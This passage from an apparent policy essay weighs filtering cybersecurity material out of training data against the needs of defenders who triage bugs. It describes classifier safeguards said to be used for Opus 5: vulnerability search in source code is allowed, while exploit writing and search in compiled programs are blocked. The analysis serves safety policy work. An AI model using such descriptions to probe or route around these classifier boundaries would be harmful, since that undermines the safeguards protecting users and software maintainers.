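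The material that defenders use to sort bugs is unusually easy to filter, because CVE entries have numbers in a fixed format, the CWE list is on a public website, and severity scores follow a standard notation. A model trained without this material could still report that a length of 17 changes address 1016, but it might not recognise the mistake as CWE-120, connect it with earlier cases, or know that security teams treat such errors as urgent. Attackers don't need CWE numbers, but a maintainer with hundreds of reports needs to know which to read first, which describe the same flaw, and what to tell users. A filter that worked this way would leave maintainers with just as many bugs and less help sorting them.

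The damage might be easy to repair, though, because the definitions and scoring rules are short and a defender could include them in the prompt. The open-book results in biology suggest that a filtered model could use them. An attacker could supply exploit write-ups in the same way, but would need to know which ones to look for, and a complicated attack may draw on many. A narrow filter that removed detailed exploit write-ups and kept catalogues, advisories and secure-coding guides would therefore probably harm defenders less than a broad one, though it would do little against an attacker who only wants to find a crash.

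Anthropic draws a similar line for Opus 5 with classifiers that check what people ask the model to do. By default, they allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code but block requests to write exploits. They also block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, a kind of search that Anthropic considers more common in attacks. The company lifts some of these blocks for verified defenders, which would be harder if it had to add knowledge that the model had never learned.
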